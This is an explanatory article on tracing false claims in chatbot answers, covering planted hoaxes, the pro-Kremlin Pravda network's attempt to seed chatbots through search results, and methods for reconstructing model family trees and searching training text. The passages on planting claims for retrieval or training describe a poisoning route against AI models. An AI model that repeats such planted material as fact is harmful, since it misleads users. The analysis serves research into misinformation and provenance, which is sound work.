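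Germain had also planted a list of traffic police who were good at hula-hooping. During the interview, Google's AI Overview still presented it as fact, naming Sergeant Danny Chen of Portland and Officer Maria "The Spinner" Rodriguez of Miami, and it brought up Germain's website. The officers' names are easier to trace to their source than the hot-dog title because Germain invented both officers, while a chatbot might call a well-known technology journalist a champion for many reasons.

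### Telling retrieval from stored knowledge

Speed stops being useful once a claim has been online for a year or so, because newer models may have learned it in training. A tester can then combine the search-off check with a second one, using a model whose training ended before anyone posted the claim. Together they give four cases:

| | Search off | Search on |
|---|---|---|
| Training ended before the claim appeared | A model that repeats it is guessing or following the question | A model that repeats it probably found it by searching |
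| Training ended after the claim appeared | A model that repeats it probably learned it in training | Either route is possible |

The older model with search off is the control. If it produces the claim, either the question contains too much of the claim or the claim is older than the tester thought.

The surest way to rule out web search is to run a model with published weights on a computer with no internet connection. A chat service may draw on earlier conversations or fetch a page without making this obvious. The developer's stated cut-off date may refer only to pretraining, and post-training can add later text.

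A negative result is harder to interpret than a positive one, because models don't memorise everything in their training text. The tester should therefore ask in several ways and give the model the opening of the original text to continue, as Snoswell and colleagues did with "vegetative electron microscopy". Neither Scientific American's interview with Osmanovic Thunström nor Smithsonian magazine's article describes a test of bixonimania with search off, so it is unclear from them whether any model had learned of the disease in training.

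### The dispute over the Pravda network

Propagandists plant false claims on a much larger scale. The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that spread pro-Kremlin stories, and The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* puts its output at around 3.6 million articles. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported how ten chatbots responded to false claims from the network. AIN's *ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini and other chatbots spread Russian propaganda* (2025) lists the chatbots, which include most of the best-known assistants. They repeated the false claim in 33.5% of their answers, debunked it in 48.2%, and were inconclusive in 18.2%.

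Commentators called the network's strategy "LLM grooming", and many took this to mean that Russia had corrupted the models' training. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) reflects this interpretation in its title, but the NewsGuard passage it quotes refers to the chatbots' "retrieved data". The distinction matters in practice because a company can block a website from its search results immediately, but a claim learned in training stays in the weights until somebody changes them.

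*LLMs grooming or data voids* (2025), published in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, disputed NewsGuard's account. Alyukov, Makhortykh, Voronovici and Sydorova asked four chatbots 13 questions, repeating each question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern. Only 5% of the 416 answers supported a false claim. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (NPR, August 2026) describes a further test, carried out with NewsGuard, in which six chatbots debunked false stories from Russia, China and Iran about three-quarters of the time.

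| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues | NPR and NewsGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | Published March 2025 | 22 April 2025 | Mid-July 2026 |
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Questions | Based on Pravda claims; full set not published | 5 from NewsGuard, 3 on widely debunked claims, 5 on details found only in Pravda stories | 30 on 15 false stories, half neutral and half assuming the story was true |
| Answers | 450 | 416 | 180 |
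| Result | 33.5% repeated the claim | 5% supported the claim | About 75% debunked the claim |

The results are less contradictory than they look, because NPR and NewsGuard counted different things. NPR counted muddled answers as failures, so its figure of about 25% is best compared with NewsGuard's 52%, which includes both false and inconclusive answers. Chatbots may have improved between the two tests, but the stories and the wording of the questions also changed.

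The gap between 33.5% and 5% is harder to explain. Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for using obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and for mixing up answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. NewsGuard did have a separate category for answers that debunked a claim, but outsiders can't check how well it applied its coding rules without seeing them. The choice of questions can't explain the whole gap either. Alyukov and colleagues took five of their questions from NewsGuard, and those five produced 160 answers. Even if all 21 false answers in their study had come from those questions, the rate would be only 13%. The smaller set of chatbots probably accounts for some of the remaining difference, and companies may have fixed the problem in the weeks after NewsGuard's report. Google and Microsoft did change some responses after NPR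 contacted them.

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the links to Pravda websites to "data voids", topics on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. Of the 34 answers with such links, 20 were to questions based on details found only in Pravda stories and 14 were to NewsGuard's questions. None of the 96 answers about widely debunked claims had such links. This pattern fits the explanation that chatbots cite Pravda when their searches find little else. But only three questions covered widely debunked claims, and most of the chatbots gave nearly the same answer each time, so the 416 answers provide much less evidence than 416 independent answers would.

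They also doubt that the chatbots made up the false answers, because different chatbots are unlikely to invent the same falsehood. This shared-error argument is weak here because the questions came from the false claims, so two chatbots could agree with a claim without having found it elsewhere.

Data voids and deliberate manipulation are compatible explanations. Lawfare describes how propagandists can fill these voids on purpose, and a network that publishes millions of articles will fill many of them without aiming at any. In *‘Data Voids’ Cause AI Models to Spread Russian Disinformation*, even NewsGuard's co-chief executive, Gordon Crovitz, blames the voids. The remaining disagreement is mostly about Russia's intentions and how often ordinary users see the resulting false claims. The evidence favours search as the route by which the claims reach models' answers, although none of the three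 tests compared answers with search on and off.

Pravda stories can also reach chatbots through other websites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found that Wikipedia contributors regularly used the network's sites as sources. A model could learn a claim from Wikipedia and repeat it without having processed a Pravda page, so blocking the network's domains would not prevent this.

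In the study by Alyukov and colleagues, only four of the 21 false answers used a Pravda link as support. The other 17 may have come from different websites, from training or from the wording of the question. Even when an answer links to a page, the page may not contain the claim. NPR cites research in which about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews lacked support in the cited sources. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) separately checks whether the cited sources are credible and whether they support the answer, and someone tracing a claim mainly needs the second check.

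A chatbot can also misidentify where a claim came from. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to the French magazine *Le Point*. The magazine had published no such story. Pro-Russian websites had spread the claim and the false attribution through a video that imitated the magazine's branding.

### After a hoax becomes public

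After *Nature* reported on bixonimania, publicity made the word unreliable as a tracer, as it had with "vegetative electron microscopy". News articles and a Wikipedia page now mention the word along with the pink eyelids and the blue light, and people may have copied chatbot answers about it back onto the web.

The hot-dog contest went through the same change in less than a month. A reader's comment on Schneier's post, dated 25 February 2026, quotes an answer from xAI's Grok that calls Germain's article "deliberately fake". The answer also gives the article's title, the name of the championship and the 7.5 hot dogs that Germain claimed to have eaten. A model could later repeat all these details from the correction without having learned anything from the original page.

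Germain suspects that his own debunking strengthened the false claim in search results. But NPR reports that Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and other researchers found that fact-checking articles can greatly improve models' answers once the articles are in the training data.

Researchers could keep planted claims traceable for longer by giving each page its own version of a detail. If the blog post had put the rate of bixonimania at one in 70,000 and the preprint at one in 90,000, Perplexity's answer would have indicated which one it came from. Researchers could also leave a few of the planted details out of everything they publish about the hoax. A model that later produced one of them would almost certainly have got it from the planted page or a copy.

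Planted claims, like the published case studies, are not a reliable measure of how often false claims reach chatbots. A search for bixonimania in April 2024 could find only the hoax, whereas a wrong length for the Harnby tunnel would appear alongside pages that give the right one.

They also leave the cause uncertain when a model has learned the claim in training. If the training corpus contained the blog posts, the preprints and the *Cureus* paper, knowing who invented bixonimania would not show which of these sources led the model to repeat it.

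## Family trees of the models themselves

A model can repeat the bixonimania hoax without having processed any page about it, if its developer built it from another model that had. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, so the new model keeps much of what the old one learned, including its errors. A developer can also train a model on answers that another model wrote, as with the WildChat conversations in Olmo's post-training. Someone tracing a claim therefore needs to know which models came from which.

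Public records of which model was built from which are incomplete. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, lets developers name the model they started from, but Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* that this is optional and nobody verifies it. Several research teams have therefore tried to work out the family tree from the models' behaviour.

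### Trees built from similar answers

*PhyloLM* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024) compares language models using a measure that geneticists use to compare populations. The researchers took lines of mathematics or computer code, cut each off after 20 to 100 characters and had every model continue it. Models divide words into tokens differently, so the researchers compared only the first four characters of each continuation. They settled on 128 unfinished lines with 32 continuations of each, or 4,096 short requests per model.

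If $P_A(a \mid g)$ is the share of model A's continuations of line $g$ that begin with the characters $a$, the similarity of models A and B is

$$S(A,B) = \frac{\sum_g \sum_a P_A(a \mid g)\,P_B(a \mid g)}{\sqrt{\sum_g \sum_a P_A(a \mid g)^2 \;\sum_g \sum_a P_B(a \mid g)^2}}$$

and the distance between them is $D = -\log S$. Suppose the only line asks for the length of the Harnby tunnel. Model A begins with "2,91" three times out of four and "2,19" otherwise, while model B is evenly split. Their similarity is about 0.89 and their distance about 0.11. Two models with identical habits have a distance of zero.

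Neighbour joining then turns the distances into a tree. To test the method, Yax and colleagues used nine Mistral-family models whose developers had disclosed how they were related. Four were ancestors of the others, so the researchers ran the method on the remaining five. With the mathematical lines, it recovered the true tree exactly. With the computer code, it got the branches right but put the root in the wrong place. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because five models can form only 15 trees without a root, so a random guess would sometimes be right.

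The larger trees, covering 111 open models and 45 closed ones, are harder to interpret. Mistral 7B is the direct ancestor of several models in the set, but neighbour joining places every model at the tip of a branch, so the tree shows Mistral 7B as a relative of its descendants rather than as their ancestor. Chat services also add hidden text to each request. Only 14 of the closed models could continue exactly the same text as the open ones, so Yax and colleagues drew a separate tree for the rest.

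Most models ended up near others from the same family on the tree, but OPT, Pythia and a small Falcon model were mixed together. These three come from different developers who all used a version of Common Crawl. So two models can be neighbours because they were trained on similar web pages, even if neither descends from the other. Similar ability may also bring models closer together, since the distances predicted their scores on six standard tests, with an average correlation of 0.68 between predicted and actual scores.

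In *LLM DNA*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared whole answers instead of their first few characters. They gave 305 models the same 600 prompts and converted each answer into an embedding. For each model, they joined the 600 embeddings into one long list of numbers and shortened it with a random projection, which roughly preserves the distances between lists. They measured the distance between two models as the straight-line distance between their shortened lists.

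For validation, the researchers took 83 pairs of models that Hugging Face listed as related and 83 pairs chosen at random. They trained a classifier on four-fifths of the pairs, and with the best-scoring embedding program it sorted the rest correctly 93% of the time. Using PhyloLM's distances gave 74%, and assuming that models from the same organisation are related gave 59%. Each test set had only about 33 pairs, though the researchers repeated the test with five random seeds. The test was also fairly easy, because two models picked at random from 153 organisations usually have little in common. Telling a model's parent from its sibling would be much harder.

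The classifier's accuracy is also little evidence that the tree Wu and colleagues drew with neighbour joining is correct. They rooted the tree at its midpoint, which assumes a steady rate of change, yet they concluded from it that the Qwen and Gemma families had changed faster than Llama. If that is true, the root may be in the wrong place. They also cite the step from Llama 2 to Llama 3 as a sign that the tree follows real evolution, but Meta trained Llama 3 from scratch, so it succeeded Llama 2 as a product without inheriting its weights.

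Branch lengths are a poor guide to how much training separates two models. When the researchers fine-tuned a Llama 3 model on ten mathematics problems, it moved 0.69 units from where it started. Fine-tuning on 10,000 problems moved it only slightly further, to 0.80.

Both teams' distances average over hundreds of prompts, so a single wrong tunnel length would barely affect them. This helps with tracing a false claim, because the tree of models doesn't depend on that claim. Manuscript editors lack this advantage, since they have to use the same errors to build the tree and to explain how the errors spread.

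### Which model is the parent

Similarity can't show which of two models came first, because A is as similar to B as B is to A. TRACE-Edge, the main method Ogawa and colleagues propose, infers the direction from a one-way effect of training. Fine-tuning a model on a set of examples raises the probability it assigns to them, and models later built from it tend to keep some of the increase.

The method uses a set of test examples for each task on which someone may have fine-tuned a model, such as mathematics or translation. For a question $x$ with answer $y$, the researchers supply the answer themselves and record the logarithm of the probability that model $m$ assigns to each token. The average over the answer is $S_m(x,y)$. The log-likelihood deviation from model $f$ to model $m$ on task $\tau$ is then the average difference over the task's $n$ test examples:

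$$\delta_\tau(f \to m) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \bigl[S_m(x_i,y_i) - S_f(x_i,y_i)\bigr]$$

Swapping the two models reverses the sign, so this measure has a direction. If $f$ is the parent of $m$, the deviation should be clearly positive for the one task on which the developer trained $m$ and close to zero for the others. If $f$ is a grandparent, at least two tasks should have positive deviations. If $f$ is a descendant of $m$, at least one should be negative, and if the two are on separate branches, there should be deviations of both signs. TRACE-Edge combines these expectations into a score for each possible link:

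$$s(f \to m) = \delta_{(1)} - \max\bigl(\delta_{(2)},\, |\delta_{\min}|\bigr)$$

Here $\delta_{(1)}$ and $\delta_{(2)}$ are the largest and second-largest deviations, and $\delta_{\min}$ is the smallest. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a base model on mathematics to make model M, then fine-tunes M on translation to make model T. The first step raises the mathematics figure by 0.5, and the second raises the translation figure by 0.3.

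| Possible link | Mathematics | Translation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base → M | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| M → T | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Base → T | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| T → M | 0 | −0.3 | −0.3 |

The program then looks for the maximum spanning directed tree. This is the set of links with the highest total score in which every model except the root has exactly one parent and there are no loops. In this example, the tree is Base → M → T, with a total score of 0.8. Making both M and T children of the base model would score 0.7.

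The score can fail if one task has a much stronger effect than another. If the mathematics training had raised its figure by 0.9, the link from the base model to T would score 0.6, twice the score of the true link from M to T, and the program would choose the wrong parent. This could well happen in practice, since Ogawa and colleagues found a far larger deviation for their mathematics task than for the others.

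They tested the method on 25 trees, made by fine-tuning three base models on seven tasks. The trees followed five designs, each repeated with five random seeds. Twenty trees had seven models: a base model, two children and four grandchildren. The other five also had two great-grandchildren. The main measure was the share of models, excluding the base model, whose parent a method named correctly. A random choice would be right about 17% of the time on a seven-model tree. Naming the base model as every other model's parent scores 32% across all the trees, which is a fairer minimum standard.

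| Method | Tested with the actual training examples | Tested with other examples of the same tasks |
|---|---|---|
| TRACE-Set | 0.837 | 0.500 |
| TRACE-Edge | 0.740 | 0.558 |
| Similarity of outputs | 0.620 | 0.507 |
| Base model as every parent | 0.317 | 0.317 |

TRACE-Set is a simpler method by the same team. It lists the tasks on which each model has clearly improved over the base model, then looks for a parent whose list is one task shorter. The researchers set the threshold for a clear improvement using the other designs. TRACE-Set did better than TRACE-Edge when they tested with the actual training examples, perhaps because it is less sensitive to one task with a very large effect. On the trees that start from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, TRACE-Edge averaged 0.667, or four correct parents out of six. Attaching both children of the mathematics model to the base model would produce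 that score, but so could other mistakes.

When TRACE-Edge uses other examples of the same tasks instead of the training examples, its lead over plain similarity shrinks to about five percentage points, which is small given how much the results varied between trees. On the 8-billion-parameter trees, it found only 23% of the parents, fewer than always naming the base model would find. The method seems to detect a model's memory of particular examples more than its skill at a task. The deviations correctly identified 22 of 24 tasks inherited from an ancestor with the training examples, but only 11 with other examples. An outsider will rarely have the actual training examples, so the lower accuracy is probably more realistic.

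TRACE-Edge also depends on several assumptions:

- Every model in the tree is available, with no missing generations.
- The tester knows all the tasks used for fine-tuning.
- Each model has one parent, which rules out merged models.
- The tester can see the probabilities that each model assigns to a supplied answer.
- The tester knows which model is the root.

Ogawa and colleagues relax the last assumption by choosing as the root the model whose average log-likelihood varies least between tasks. This method found the true root in 22 of the 25 trees with the training examples and in 15 with other examples. Using the estimated root reduced TRACE-Edge's accuracy to 0.710 and 0.475, respectively.

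The first assumption is the least realistic for commercial models. A company may train many intermediate versions and release only the last, just as a late copy of a medieval text may survive when all the earlier ones are lost. TRACE-Edge would then label one of the available models as the parent, because it cannot represent a missing one.

Family trees are much easier to reconstruct with access to the models' weights. When the researchers linked models by the distance between their weights, they recovered every parent–child link in all 25 trees, but not which model in each pair was the parent. An earlier method, MoTHer, also identifies the parent, using a statistic that describes how the weights' values are distributed. Methods based on answers or probabilities are mainly useful for models whose developers keep the weights private.

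### Placing a claim on the tree

Once the tree is known, a tracer can ask every model on it about the claim and work out the minimum number of times the claim must have arisen. Suppose a base model has two fine-tuned children, Fern and Moss. Fern's children are Fern-1 and Fern-2, and Moss's are Moss-1 and Moss-2. Fern, Fern-1, Fern-2 and Moss-1 give the length of the Harnby tunnel as 2,914 metres, while the base model, Moss and Moss-2 give the correct 2,194.

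The smallest number of changes that fits these answers is two: the error entered once when a developer turned the base model into Fern, and again when a developer turned Moss into Moss-1. Both models built from Fern inherited the error from it. The tracer can therefore start with the examples used in those two rounds of fine-tuning and leave the base model's enormous pretraining corpus for later.

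A false claim that enters the tree at two points may still come from one person's mistake, for example if both rounds of fine-tuning included the same quiz question. The number of entry points shows how many times training introduced the claim into this family of models, but only the training text can show whether it came from the same source each time.

Missing models can change the conclusion. If the base model and Moss were unavailable, a single change would be enough to explain the remaining answers, because the base model could have learned the false length and Moss-2 could have lost it. Fitch's rule for counting changes would select this explanation, although it is wrong. The tracer would then search the pretraining corpus for an error that came from fine-tuning.

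A model's answer is also less definite than a reading in a manuscript. Fine-tuning may teach a model to say "I don't know" without removing the false length from its weights, so the claim would seem to disappear in one generation and return in the next. It would help to ask each model several times and to compare the probabilities it assigns to "2,914" and "2,194". Like the deviation in TRACE-Edge, a sudden rise in the false figure's probability between parent and child would suggest where the error entered. But one sentence is a much noisier test than the 100 examples per task that Ogawa and colleagues used.

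The method works only within a family of models that descend from the same weights. Neighbour joining can connect Llama, Qwen and Mistral in a single tree, but the point where their branches meet doesn't represent a model that ever existed. If all three repeat a false claim, counting changes might place the claim at that point, as though the models had inherited it from a common ancestor. More likely, their developers used some of the same text or the models made the same mistake independently.

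It is unclear whether anyone has yet placed a false claim on a tree of models in this way. PhyloLM, LLM DNA and TRACE-Edge look for relationships between models and do not trace individual claims.

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) comes fairly close to a family tree of models by grouping 37 of them according to the wrong answers they share. Bradley used MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with more than 12,000 questions, most with ten options. For each pair of models, he took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often they chose the same wrong option. Every pair agreed more often than random guessing would predict, by about 13 standard deviations for the median pair and almost three for the lowest.

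The resulting tree separated most closed models from open ones and grouped Anthropic's models together. But it failed to link Llama-3-70B-Instruct to Llama-3-70B, the model it was fine-tuned from. The fine-tuned model looked very different from all the others. Evidently, fine-tuning can change a model's mistakes so much that they no longer reveal its parent.

Bradley also found seven questions on which at least 36 of the 37 models chose the same "wrong" answer. In six of these, the official answer was wrong or more than one option was correct. A tracer therefore has to check that a shared answer is actually wrong before using it as evidence of descent.

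### Why unrelated models make the same mistake

Counting how often a claim arose works best if models seldom make the same mistake independently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses results from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models agree when both are wrong.

| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
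| Agreement when both models are wrong | 42.3% | 60% |
| Agreement expected from random wrong answers | 12.7% | 33.3% |

The expected figures are probably too low, because they treat every wrong option as equally likely. People who write multiple-choice tests try to include at least one plausible wrong answer, and two students who had never met would often choose the same one. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) uses a better comparison, which accounts for each model's own pattern of wrong answers, such as a preference for the first option. It found some shared errors between GPT-4.1 and Claude models on 46 difficult science questions, but one of the comparisons included only 12 questions that both models got wrong, and the result was not statistically significant. The models usually gave the same wrong answer when asked again.

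Descent explains some of the agreement that Kim and colleagues measured. Two Llama models, one built from the other's line with image processing added, chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time on HELM. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 agreed even more often, on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated relationship between them. Both models were wrong on about 3,100 questions, or 22% of the test, and they gave different wrong answers to only about four. Independent training is very unlikely to produce such a close match, but a mistake in the leaderboard's records could.

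Most pairs agree far less than that, and for them accuracy can matter more than coming from the same company. According to the team's statistical model, two models of average accuracy from different companies give the same wrong answer to about 60% of the HELM questions they both miss. If both are one standard deviation more accurate than average, the figure rises to about 74%. Coming from the same company adds only about two percentage points. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where the researchers also knew the models' architectures, the same increase in accuracy adds about five points, a shared company nearly seven and a shared architecture nearly eight.

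Better models may share a larger proportion of their mistakes partly because they no longer make careless ones, and the questions they still get wrong are those with a misleading option. They have also usually been trained on more of the same web text, so they may have learned the same misconceptions from it. The study's statistical model can't separate these explanations because it doesn't include each model's training data. The language models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones are more accurate. If the pattern has continued, the newer models make fewer mistakes but share a larger proportion of them.

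Even the wording of the options can produce agreement. Bradley asked GPT-4o nine reading-comprehension questions 1,200 times each, after removing the passage that contained the answer. On three of the questions, it chose the same wrong option more than 99% of the time. He then removed the question too, leaving only the options, and in one of these cases the model still strongly favoured the same one. It was probably responding to how the options were phrased, though such a consistent error might look like a memorised false claim.

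Testing models at different stages of training can help separate the possible causes. If several companies' base models give the false length before any post-training, shared web text is a good explanation. If the base models give the right length and only their fine-tuned versions are wrong, the tracer should look for a post-training set that the companies have in common, or for another model whose answers they all used. If one model descends from another, the two should also resemble each other on many questions unrelated to tunnels.

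Similar ability is the hardest explanation for shared errors to exclude, but open-ended questions reduce the problem. A multiple-choice question may have only three wrong options, so two models can easily choose the same one. Two capable models that knew nothing about the Harnby tunnel would be unlikely to both give its length as 2,914, and even less likely to misspell the engineer's surname in the same way.

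## Searching the training text for the claim

If several models misspell the Harnby engineer's surname in the same way, the most direct way to find a possible source is to search their training text. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this in a few seconds. The system highlights the parts of an answer that appear word for word in the training data and lists documents that contain them. For OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, it searches 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens, from pretraining through post-training.

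### How OLMoTrace finds a match

The search is fast because it uses a suffix array. A suffix is the text from any position in the corpus to the end. A program sorts all the suffixes alphabetically and stores their order, which puts every occurrence of "Harnby" in one block of the list. The search finds that block by repeatedly halving the part of the list left to check, which takes only about 40 steps even with trillions of tokens.

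OLMoTrace finds the longest match that starts at each token of the answer. Liu and colleagues found a way to do this with one lookup per token, instead of looking up "Harnby", then "Harnby canal", and so on until nothing matches. The program searches for the whole remainder of the answer, which is almost never in the corpus, and notes where it would belong in the sorted list of suffixes. One of the two suffixes next to that place must share the longest opening with the remainder, so the program only has to compare those two with it.

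A match can't continue past a full stop or cut a word in half, and the program drops any match that lies inside a longer one. It then keeps the rarest. For a span $s$ with tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$, it multiplies how frequent each token is in the training data:

$$P(s) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(t_i)$$

Long spans and unusual words make this product small. For an answer of $L$ tokens, OLMoTrace keeps the $\lceil 0.05L \rceil$ spans with the lowest products and fetches up to ten documents for each, choosing at random if there are more. It then merges overlapping spans and ranks the documents with BM25, a standard keyword-search formula, using the question and answer as search terms. In a test on 98 conversations with answers averaging 458 tokens, finding the spans and fetching the documents took 4.46 seconds.

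An answer of average length keeps 23 spans, but an answer of 20 tokens or fewer keeps only one. If a model replies with a single sentence about the Harnby tunnel, the surviving span could be "Harnby canal tunnel", and the documents fetched for it might all omit the tunnel's length. Someone tracing the false figure would do better to search the corpus for "2,914 metres" directly.

The ranking also doesn't place documents higher for containing the error. GPT-4o rated 63% of the top-ranked documents relevant, but "relevant" meant only that they were on the right topic, so a page with the correct length would be as relevant as one with the wrong length.

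### What a match proves

In one of the paper's examples, OLMo wrote that the Space Needle in Seattle "was built for the 1962 World Fair". OLMoTrace displayed training documents that contained the same words. For most pretraining documents, users can also see the original web address and judge whether the source is reliable.

The match proves only that the phrase was in the training text, not that it is true. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the documents as supporting evidence or as causes of the answer. The model may have learned the date from other pages that worded it differently. Jiacheng Liu went further in an interview with GeekWire, saying that some documents "just contain wrong things" and ended up misleading the model. It is plausible that such documents misled the model, but a search can't show that they did.

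Short matches may also be coincidences. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, built a similar tool, SimpleTrace, because OLMoTrace's full code isn't public. They ran it on sentences that did not appear in full in the training data. These sentences still had matches of 6.5 to 8 tokens on average, and the longest was 49, so the researchers count matches of at least 50 tokens separately.

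A false claim about a tunnel's length takes perhaps a dozen tokens, too few to pass that threshold. Its value as evidence has to depend on how unlikely the words are, which is how editors judge a shared error. Finding "Harnby" and "2,914 metres" in one sentence would be good evidence of a connection, while a longer run of stock phrases might not be evidence at all.

Long matches with the training text are rare in normal use. Barmina and colleagues gave three open base models ordinary sentences to continue, and under 3% of the continuations contained a match of 50 tokens or more. Post-training could raise or lower this rate.

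SimpleTrace also corrects a flaw in how OLMoTrace merges overlapping spans, by merging two spans only if the combined text also occurs in the corpus. Suppose a model writes that "the Harnby tunnel, which opened in 1811 and is 2,914 metres long, is still in use". One training document contains "the Harnby tunnel, which opened in 1811". Another, about a different tunnel, contains "which opened in 1811 and is 2,914 metres long". OLMoTrace would merge these spans into a single highlight, although no document contains the whole phrase. The user would seem to have found the source of a false claim, even though both documents could be correct and the model had put the claim together itself.

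### What happens when the wording changes

Exact matching works less well when a model changes the words it copies. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2026) tested this on computer code, where programmers and models often rename things. The fragments came from a collection of 100,000 pieces of code. Any word of more than three letters that appeared at least three times in a fragment had a 20% chance of being randomly renamed. The test was whether each method could find the piece of code the fragment came from.

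The scores below are mean reciprocal ranks. A method scores 100% if it always ranks the true source first and 50% if it always ranks it second. The hybrid method is the team's own.

| Length of fragment in tokens | OLMoTrace | Hybrid method |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 26.1% | 10.5% |
| 15 | 31.4% | 35.0% |
| 30 | 39.2% | 68.9% |
| 60 | 44.3% | 89.6% |
| 120 | 53.4% | 95.4% |
| 480 | 67.3% | 99.3% |

Each renamed word interrupts what would otherwise be one long match, so the fragment breaks into short spans that many other files also contain, and the true source drops in the ranking. Seven-token fragments rarely contain a renamed word, so OLMoTrace does better on them, though neither method does well.

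The hybrid method first picks 100 pieces of code with similar embeddings. It then compares fingerprints, which are numbers calculated from overlapping strings of five characters. A changed word alters only the fingerprints around it, so the rest still match.

The comparison slightly favors the hybrid over OLMoTrace, because the hybrid's scores come from tests that applied the renaming procedure only half the time. This probably explains little of the 45-point gap at 60 tokens, since raising the chance of renaming from 20% to 60% lowered the hybrid's scores by only about three points on average. More seriously, the paper gives no OLMoTrace scores for unchanged code, so it is unclear how much of the shortfall the renaming caused.

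Paraphrase should be harder still, because it can change a sentence's grammar and word order as well as the names. If a page contains "the canal tunnel at Harnby is 2,914 metres long" and a model writes "at 2,914 metres, Harnby's tunnel", the longest match is "2,914 metres", which could also be the height of a mountain. Fingerprints would not help much either. Gurioli and colleagues left out looser copies of code because each may be based on one source or many, so there may be no single right answer.

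Some newer search tools can find a phrase even when its wording differs slightly. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) combines a suffix array with word embeddings, so a search also finds phrases with words replaced, added or dropped. In a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, the phrase "olympics gold medalist" had 838 exact matches, but the tool also found "olympic gold medalist", which occurred 95,816 times. Half of all searches took less than a tenth of a second.

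Yoneda and colleagues also used SoftMatcha 2 to look for test questions that had leaked into the corpus. Exact matching flagged 338 of 2,564 questions. The tolerant search flagged another 36, and the researchers confirmed 29 of them as real matches. Eleven of those were the same question with different numbers. Finding such variants is useful for a tracer, because a page that repeats the sentence with the tunnel's length as 2,194 or 2,941 metres is also a witness. But SoftMatcha 2 compares texts word by word and can't connect "U.S." with "United States", so it would presumably miss "nearly three kilometres".

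Sometimes a false claim has no source in the training text. Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI, describes a study in which Olmo 3 seemed to answer questions about 12% to 18% of the drugs tested by relying on part of the drug's name, such as the ending "-olol". If such a guess is wrong, the training text may contain many true statements about similar drugs but no document that makes the false claim.

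### From search results to a stemma

To draw a stemma, a tracer needs every surviving copy of the claim, including copies with different wording. OLMoTrace returns at most ten documents per span, which is enough to show that a phrase occurs, but a widely copied claim may be on thousands of pages. When Barmina and colleagues searched for 360 passages taken from training documents, SimpleTrace, which has the same limit, missed the original document for three of them. Each of those three passages was in more than ten documents, and the random sample left out the original.

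The tracer also needs dates, but a corpus may record only when a crawler saved a page. Ai2 (2025), discussing research on models' knowledge cut-offs, notes that recent crawls can include outdated pages. For the same reason, Barmina and colleagues did not treat a recent crawl date as proof that a page was new. The problem is worse in Olmo 3's corpus because the team kept the most recently crawled page from each cluster of near-copies.

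Links between pages would be the best evidence of how the claim was copied. If the travel company's listing credited the canal enthusiast's website with a link, nobody would need to infer the connection from a misspelled surname. But a plain-text corpus usually omits hyperlinks, so the tracer has to look for them on the live page or an archived copy.

Even a perfect search can't find pages that engineers removed as near-copies. Many teams identify these with MinHash, which splits each document into short overlapping sequences of words and compares compact summaries of them. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025), which used sequences of 13 tokens, reports that this caught lightly paraphrased and reordered text, the copies an editor would use to build a tree of how a claim was copied.

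The five Harnby pages show how easily this could happen. Suppose that each page has 500 tokens, that the pages differ only in the five details from the earlier table, and that each detail is a single token. A page then has 488 sequences of 13 tokens, and each changed detail alters 13 of them. For two pages that differ in $k$ widely spaced details, the share of sequences in common is

$$J = \frac{488 - 13k}{488 + 13k}$$

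Pages C and D differ in one detail, so they share about 95% of their sequences. Pages B and E differ in all five details and still share 76%. A filter could easily put all five pages in one cluster and keep only one. If it kept E, the corpus would contain the false length but nothing to compare it with. The quiz question would survive, because it repeats one fact in a completely different text.

Engineers could keep the near-copies with little effect on training. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) describes a corpus of European Portuguese web pages. Its software normally keeps one document from each cluster of near-copies and records a weight based on the cluster's size, but it can also keep every duplicate and label each with its cluster and the cluster's size. A developer could then train on one copy from each cluster and store the rest for anyone who wants to trace a claim.

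If near-copies have been removed from a corpus, a tracer can search the original crawl instead. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, made 46 terabytes of text searchable, including three Common Crawl collections from early 2025. Their index is less than half the size of the text and also covers information about each document. They estimate that indexing all of Common Crawl would take 1,200 days on one large machine, or 19 hours on 1,500 of them. This is expensive but feasible, though searches would still find only exact matches.

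### Open and closed training text

These searches need access to the training text, which few developers provide. When Ai2 announced Olmo 3 in November 2025, it named Stanford's Marin and the Swiss model Apertus as other models with public training data, code and weights. Barmina and colleagues note that requiring access to the training text rules out most models with published weights. The companies behind the largest commercial models don't publish their training text, so outsiders can't search it.

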